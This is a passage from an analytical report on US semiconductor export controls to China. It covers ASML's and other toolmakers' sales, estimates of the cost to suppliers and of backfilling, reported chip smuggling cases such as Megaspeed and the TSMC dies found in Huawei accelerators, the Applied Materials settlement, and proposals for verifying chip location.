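Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales often mix two measures. Caixin Global reports 29 percent for 2023, 36 percent for 2024 and 33 percent for 2025, which makes the 2024 peak look small. Its 2024 figure is a share of total sales, including servicing and upgrades, while the other two match ASML's figures for new machines alone. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* uses sales of new machines for both 2024 and 2025 and finds a much larger drop, from 41 to 33 percent.

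In 2024, servicing and upgrades in China brought ASML roughly €1.3 billion, the difference between its total sales there and its sales of new machines. China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's €28.3 billion in total sales, or about €10.2 billion, and 41 percent of its €21.8 billion in new machine sales, or about €8.9 billion.

The table compares total sales over three years. The 2025 figures for China are based on the assumption that ASML earned as much from servicing there as it did in 2024.

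| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share of total sales | Sales to China | Sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36% | €10.2 billion | €18.1 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | About 28% | About €9.3 billion | About €23.4 billion |
| 2026, ASML's October forecast | €44–45 billion | About 20% | About €8.9 billion | About €35.6 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales falls by 16 percentage points over the period, but sales to China fall by only about 13 percent. Nearly all of the drop in share comes from growth in sales elsewhere. If ASML still sold China €10.2 billion of tools and servicing in 2026, China's share would be 22 percent.

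Much of that growth comes from EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to China. The company expects EUV sales to rise by more than 45 percent in 2026, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

ASML's sales in China have repeatedly exceeded its forecasts. In July 2025 it forecast that China would provide about 25 percent of that year's revenue. In October ASML (2025) warned that its Chinese sales would decline significantly in 2026. When it published its 2025 results, it expected China to provide about 20 percent of 2026 sales, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. With total sales forecast at €34 billion to €39 billion, that implied roughly €7.3 billion from China.

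China's expected share of ASML's sales had not changed by October 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), but ASML had raised its forecast of total sales. Dassen said in July that sales to China would grow along with the total and that most of the extra demand came from Chinese makers of logic chips (宁, 2026, *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%*).

### The world market for tools

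SEMI's (2026) figures show the same pattern across the industry. Worldwide sales of chipmaking tools rose 15 percent in 2025 to $135.1 billion, while spending in China fell 0.5 percent to $49.3 billion. The table also gives SEMI's totals for earlier years.

| Year | Worldwide | China | China's share | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $107.6 billion | $28.3 billion | 26% | $79.3 billion |
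| 2023 | $106.3 billion | $36.6 billion | 34% | $69.7 billion |
| 2024 | $117.1 billion | $49.6 billion | 42% | $67.5 billion |
| 2025 | $135.1 billion | $49.3 billion | 36% | $85.8 billion |

China's purchases were highest when other customers were cutting back. From 2022 to 2024, annual spending on chipmaking tools outside China fell by about $12 billion, while Chinese spending rose by about $21 billion. Without that increase, toolmakers would have gone through a two-year slump.

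Taiwan and South Korea led the recovery in 2025. Spending rose 90 percent in Taiwan, to $31.5 billion, and 26 percent in South Korea, to $25.8 billion. It fell 20 percent in North America and 41 percent in Europe, so the growth was concentrated where companies make AI processors and high-bandwidth memory.

Growth in toolmakers' worldwide sales sped up in 2026. Sales reached a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). That is almost as much as China spent on chipmaking tools in all of 2025.

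Foreign companies' sales in China can fall even when spending on chipmaking tools there is flat, because Chinese toolmakers are taking a larger share. With spending at about $49 billion a year, every 10 percentage points they gain reduces foreign suppliers' annual sales by roughly $5 billion. SEMI compiles its figures from member companies' reports, so it may miss some sales between Chinese companies.

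### What listing Chinese customers cost American suppliers

Industry totals cannot show what toolmakers would have sold without controls. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that kind of loss for American companies in general in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They looked at what happened to suppliers after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or either of two related lists.

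The study used a database of supplier and customer relationships to find the affected companies. It compared each one with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but did not sell to listed buyers. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Stock price within 20 trading days | 2.5% lower than wider market movements would predict |
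| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by 25% of its average |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New Chinese customers | 60 to 68% fewer |

The average supplier lost $857 million in market value when stock prices fell, and all 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. These figures reflect investors' estimates of the companies' lost total value, not an annual loss of revenue. They cover listings from 2010 to 2022 rather than a single round of controls.

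Suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed themselves. In the next three years, suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

The study is less informative about toolmakers after 2022 because it covers many industries and its data on revenue and employment end that year, just as the China-wide controls began. Toolmakers also found plenty of other customers afterward.

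The losses may look larger because the study limited its main comparisons of revenue, profit and employment to suppliers whose worst stock reaction was to the customer's first listing. This excluded 17 of the 156 suppliers. The economists wanted to leave out listings of minor subsidiaries, and they report that including the 17 gave similar but less precise results. The study did not measure research spending.

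### Whether foreign rivals took the lost sales

If backfilling is common, a control mostly moves sales from American companies to foreign ones. Crosignani and colleagues found some evidence of backfilling. They examined 6,372 companies outside the United States that supplied Chinese customers, including 600 that supplied listed customers. Those 600 earned more revenue after the listings, and the effect was stronger for companies in countries allied with the United States. Profits also seemed to rise, but not by a statistically significant amount.

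ASML is a poor example of backfilling, because no American company makes a competing scanner. The economists cite it because Chinese companies bought more of its machines after the United States restricted American technology, but a Chinese fab that bought an immersion scanner in 2023 did not take an order away from Lam or Applied Materials.

Tokyo Electron is a better test of backfilling, since it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. China's share of its sales rose by 20 percentage points between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, compared with 16 at Lam and 10 at Applied Materials. The larger rise is consistent with some backfilling, but all three companies were selling much more to China, so most of the increase must have come from higher demand.

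Company totals can also hide backfilling at particular fabs. Lam could lose an order from an advanced SMIC plant to Tokyo Electron and still raise its Chinese sales by supplying fabs that make older chips. The House committee found that foreign toolmakers had sold to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. Without sales figures for each fab, nobody outside the companies can say how much business American toolmakers lost to foreign ones.

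Chinese suppliers benefited too. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies formed more relationships with domestic suppliers and ended more with American ones, while their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

### Tools shipped from Singapore and Malaysia

Direct shipments of chipmaking tools from the United States to China have fallen since the controls took effect, but they are a poor measure of what American toolmakers sell there. Lam's largest factory is in Penang, Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA both build machines in Singapore. When Lam ships an etching machine from Penang to a fab in Wuxi, it appears in trade statistics as a Malaysian export, but Lam records the revenue.

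Company accounts therefore include sales to China that are not in American export data. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together had revenue from China of about $15 billion in fiscal 2023, $21 billion in fiscal 2024 and $19 billion in fiscal 2025. Anyone who looked only at American exports could mistake the move to Southeast Asia for lost sales, or for backfilling by Malaysian and Singaporean companies.

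The toolmakers had other reasons to build in Singapore and Malaysia, including lower costs and shorter distances to customers in Taiwan and South Korea. Lam opened its Penang plant in 2021, before the China-wide controls. Avoiding American rules is a less likely motive, because neither country is exempt from the foreign direct product rule for tools.

The shift matters for the American economy because a sale from Penang supports fewer factory jobs in the United States than one from an American plant, though it still helps pay for Lam's research in California.

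### Whether lost sales reduce research

The argument that controls cut research usually starts from the share of revenue that companies spend on it. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) modeled what would happen if American chipmakers lost the whole Chinese market. It estimated their 2024 sales to China at $76.7 billion and assumed that they would keep spending 17.7 percent of revenue on research:

lost research = $76.7 billion × 17.7% ≈ $13.6 billion

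That would cut the industry's research spending by about a quarter, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion. In ITIF's mildest case, controls on named companies would cost chipmakers a tenth of their Chinese revenue and cut research spending by about $1.4 billion.

The model covers chip companies, not toolmakers, and its main case is far more severe than any current control. It also assumes that these companies would not sell the goods to anyone else. When customers elsewhere are waiting, a company that loses a Chinese order may lose little or no revenue.

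Companies do not keep research at a fixed share of revenue either. ITIF calls its assumption conservative because it expects that share to fall when revenue does. But when Applied Materials' revenue fell by 38 percent in fiscal 2009, during the financial crisis, it cut research spending by only about 15 percent, so research rose from about 14 to 19 percent of revenue. Toolmakers have good reason to cut other costs first, because one that stops developing its next machine risks losing customers for years.

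The big toolmakers have raised research spending under the controls. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, it grew by about 5 percent at KLA, 15 percent at Applied Materials, 18 percent at ASML, 21 percent at Lam and 31 percent at Tokyo Electron. But Chinese orders were unusually high in these years, so the increases do not show what would happen to research spending without those orders.

ASML's 2026 results are a better test because China's share of its sales was falling. The company spent €1.3 billion on research in the second quarter, according to its *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026). At that pace it would spend €5.2 billion in a year, 11 percent more than in 2025.

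ASML could also protect its research spending by paying shareholders less. It spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025 and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. At its average gross margin, ASML's expected 2026 sales to China would earn about €5 billion after production costs. Losing all of that would hurt, but it is less than the company returned to shareholders in 2025.

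For now, ASML's sales are limited by how many machines it can make. ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than its sales for the whole year. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company plans to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and might add another 30 percent in 2028. ASML still expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both years, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record €11.7 billion in sales* (2026).

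An immersion scanner that a Chinese fab cannot buy may therefore go to a fab in Taiwan or South Korea. Older machines are less likely to find another buyer. ASML's total sales of DUV machines, which include several older types, fell from 374 in 2024 to 279 in 2025. Demand for older nodes was weak outside China, while Chinese DUV orders were stronger than ASML had expected. A ban on all sales to companies such as Hua Hong would leave ASML with older machines that few other customers want.

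### If AI demand slows

Losing Chinese customers costs toolmakers little while their order books are full, but those orders depend heavily on AI. Worldwide chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1 percent from the previous quarter (Chen, 2026). In July, SEMI (2026) forecast tool sales of $229.5 billion in 2028, citing AI as the main reason for growth. By December, SEMI (2026) had raised that forecast to $279 billion. If chipmakers cut their AI plans, the forecasts could fall just as quickly.

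Sales to China softened the last slump, so losing them would make the next one worse. Suppose ASML's sales outside China fell by 30 percent from their expected 2026 level, about twice the industry's drop outside China between 2022 and 2024. They would then be about €24.9 billion, less than ASML's total sales in 2023. Steady sales to China would bring the total to €33.8 billion, slightly more than in 2025.

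ASML could probably still pay for its research. At a gross margin of 50 percent, sales of €24.9 billion would leave €12.5 billion after production costs, and research and administration would take about €6.5 billion of that at recent rates. Smaller suppliers with thinner margins, or with products mainly for older chips, would have more trouble.

But Chinese demand may not support toolmakers' sales as it did before, even if governments add no new controls. Some of the 2023 and 2024 orders came from fabs buying ahead of controls, and those fabs already have the machines. Chinese toolmakers will also compete for more of the remaining orders. A forecast that assumes foreign toolmakers would keep all of today's Chinese sales without new controls would therefore overstate the sales lost to those controls.

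## How restricted chips and tools reach China anyway

Restricted goods have reached China at several stages of the supply chain. Smugglers have brought in Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia, Huawei got processor dies from TSMC through another company, and Applied Materials shipped tools to SMIC without the required licenses. By available estimates, the smuggled chips and the TSMC dies each added well over half as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026. The tool shipments were small compared with what Chinese fabs buy legally.

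### How many AI chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling usually starts with a sale outside China that looks legal. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main routes. Shell companies can buy small lots of chips from resellers in various countries and send them to China. Smugglers can also set up a real cloud company, buy servers in bulk and forward some of them to China. Some Chinese sellers told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys.

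In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips.

Such cases cover only discovered schemes, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts this figure for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered schemes. Its median guess is that a quarter of all diversion is discovered, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

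The other method starts with chip resales inside China, which are legal. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale method gives 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, or about a third of the AI computing power in China.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
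|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. The estimates support one another less than they appear to in the table, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modeled its resale method on the one CNAS used. Epoch AI's range may also be too narrow. Averaging the two methods narrows the range, but both use some of the same cases, so an error in those cases would not cancel out.

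Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Differences like this can have innocent causes, such as one country recording where a server was made and the other recording its next stop. But servers that smugglers label as toys would not appear in these figures.

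Tighter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that over $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 was blocked. The most popular of these chips was the B200, which was never legal to sell there, so the H20 block explains only part of the demand.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, mostly legally. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

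### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, is the most prominent suspect. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg reported that these imports contained at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is grounds for suspicion, but it is not evidence of where the chips went.

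Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he had learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in its data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

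Huang also dropped his long-standing position that there was no evidence of smuggling. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules. His statement confirms that smuggling happens, but not its scale or who is responsible.

Five days later, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment that connected Megaspeed to smuggling, apparently for the first time. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, paid for servers containing Nvidia chips for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged to ship the servers to China, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The US attorney said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.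 In the charges, prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

The other two defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang. Prosecutors had already charged both earlier in 2026 with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

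The new indictment also raises the possibility that the smuggling estimates count some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate, and together they account for about 252,000 of its 282,000 documented H100-equivalents. If all the missing Megaspeed chips were among the Super Micro ones, the documented total would fall to about 171,000. A complete overlap is unlikely, because Megaspeed reportedly also bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker.

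### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

BIS has restricted foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a processor die made by TSMC. Reuters reported that TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

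A foundry often ships its dies to another company for packaging, so it may never see the finished product. If a front company places the order, the foundry's records show a permitted customer.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million. If none failed in packaging, 2 million dies would be enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to about 760,000 H100s. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

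In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and changed what foundries have to assume. A foundry must now presume that any processor made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome that presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer comes from a trusted country and meets certain conditions. Otherwise, the finished chip generally has to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors, by this estimate:

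transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × die area

TSMC's 7 nanometer process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so an Ascend die of 665 square millimeters counts as about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC could work this out from the design, whatever the customer said the chip was for. BIS counts the transistors on all the dies in the finished package, because a designer could otherwise stay under the limit by ordering several small dies and joining them later. The count must come from a packaging company that BIS has approved, or from the foundry if it packages the chip itself outside China.

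The transistor limit would have caught Sophgo's order, but smugglers could still set up a design company in a country that BIS treats more leniently. In November 2026 BIS gave designers in countries where AI chips need a license fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Foundries must also check whether anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. These checks depend on accurate ownership records, and even investigators have had trouble identifying Megaspeed's owners.

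### How Applied Materials supplied SMIC

The Applied Materials case involved ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company built them in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC until September 2020. That month BIS told the company by letter that it needed a license, and in December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.

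Applied Materials applied for licenses, but while it waited it set up a route through South Korea. Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine for a SMIC order, then sent it to a South Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts. The subsidiary finished and tested most of the equipment and shipped it to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempted ones.

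The company thought that finishing the machines in South Korea made them foreign products, with too little American content to be subject to U.S. export controls under the de minimis rule. It relied on "substantial transformation," a concept from customs law that does not appear in the export rules. BIS concluded that the machines had remained American, so the de minimis rule did not apply.

Commercial pressure helps explain why the company did not wait. It expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if SMIC bought implanters elsewhere, and more than $1 billion if it lost all of SMIC's business. One manager wrote in January 2021 that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door."

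BIS announced its settlement with Applied Materials on February 11, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). The penalty of $252,500,300 was about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits, but the terms do not remove the machines from SMIC's fabs. The company could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits.

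Applied Materials also kept shipping products to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. The settlement does not treat those sales as violations. The affiliates rule, which is suspended, is meant to cover such affiliates.

### Why chips are easier to smuggle than tools

A server with eight Nvidia processors weighs about 130 kilograms, so a few people can load it onto a truck. Any data center with enough power and cooling can run it, and a dealer can resell it without Nvidia's help. Ascend dies are even smaller, and a standard carrier of 25 wafers can hold about 2,000 of them, so the foundry's check before production is the best chance to stop them.

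An immersion scanner arrives in many crates, and the toolmaker's engineers have to install it in a clean room. They usually know where the scanner is for as long as they service it. A government that discovers an illegal transfer can still order the toolmaker to withhold parts and repairs, although different servicing rules in the Netherlands and Japan limit the effect.

A toolmaker can know where its tool is going and still make an illegal sale. Applied Materials knew that its implanters were going to SMIC but misread the rules. In other cases, toolmakers may know which building a machine is in but not what the fab makes there or who controls the buyer. Unlike chip smugglers, who mainly hide where the chips are, a fab that wants restricted tools is more likely to hide what it will do with them.

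### How a leak at one layer weakens a control at another

Tool controls limit the dies that SMIC can make, but Huawei got some of its dies from TSMC. At the yields assumed earlier for the 910C, SMIC would have needed 62,000 to 140,000 wafers to make 2 million good dies. At 10,000 wafers a month, that would take six to fourteen months.

The TSMC dies also made Chinese fabs look more capable than they were. The dies reached China because the controls on foreign foundries failed, but anyone who counted every Ascend accelerator as Chinese production could wrongly blame the tool controls.

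Huawei could use so many dies only because Chinese companies had also stockpiled enough foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them. By 2026 memory limited Huawei's output more than dies did, so another 2 million dies would have added little, and smuggled HBM was more valuable to the company.

Smuggled Nvidia chips also weaken the tool controls, because they give Chinese buyers computing power that Chinese fabs don't have to produce. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s were smuggled into China in 2025 alone. That is nearly as much computing power as it estimates for all the accelerators Huawei will make with Chinese memory in 2026.

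ABC News connects Congress's coming vote on the MATCH Act with the uproar over Nvidia. The act restricts chipmaking tools, so it would not stop chip smuggling, though it would achieve more if officials also stopped the smuggling.

### What enforcement costs

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, less than the penalty Applied Materials later paid. According to CNAS, smugglers probably made a profit of about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement. The White House requested $313 million for the bureau for 2026. CNAS argues that extra spending could pay for itself through fines, and also proposes giving whistleblowers a share of the penalties.

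Investigators usually discover smuggling late, and money would not fix that. In the cases that *5G CATS* describes, they reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do so.

### What location checks could add

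CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. Forwarding the server's challenge to a chip in Shanghai would only add to the delay. A smuggler could fake the result by extracting the chip's key and answering from Singapore, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy.

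BIS could make periodic checks a condition of export licenses. If a chip stopped responding, officials would know which exporter and buyer to question. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for restricted chips.

Nvidia has objected to building back doors or remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against a system that can disable a chip, but a weaker one against software that only reports its location. Nvidia also has a commercial reason for caution, because Chinese regulators questioned it in 2025 about possible tracking in its H20 chip.

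Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. It helps honest data centers account for their chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that the company was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman.

Location checks would also miss a Chinese company that remotely uses chips in Malaysia, because the chips would correctly report that they are in Malaysia. If a chip stops responding, it might be smuggled, broken or in storage, so someone would still have to visit the data center to find out.
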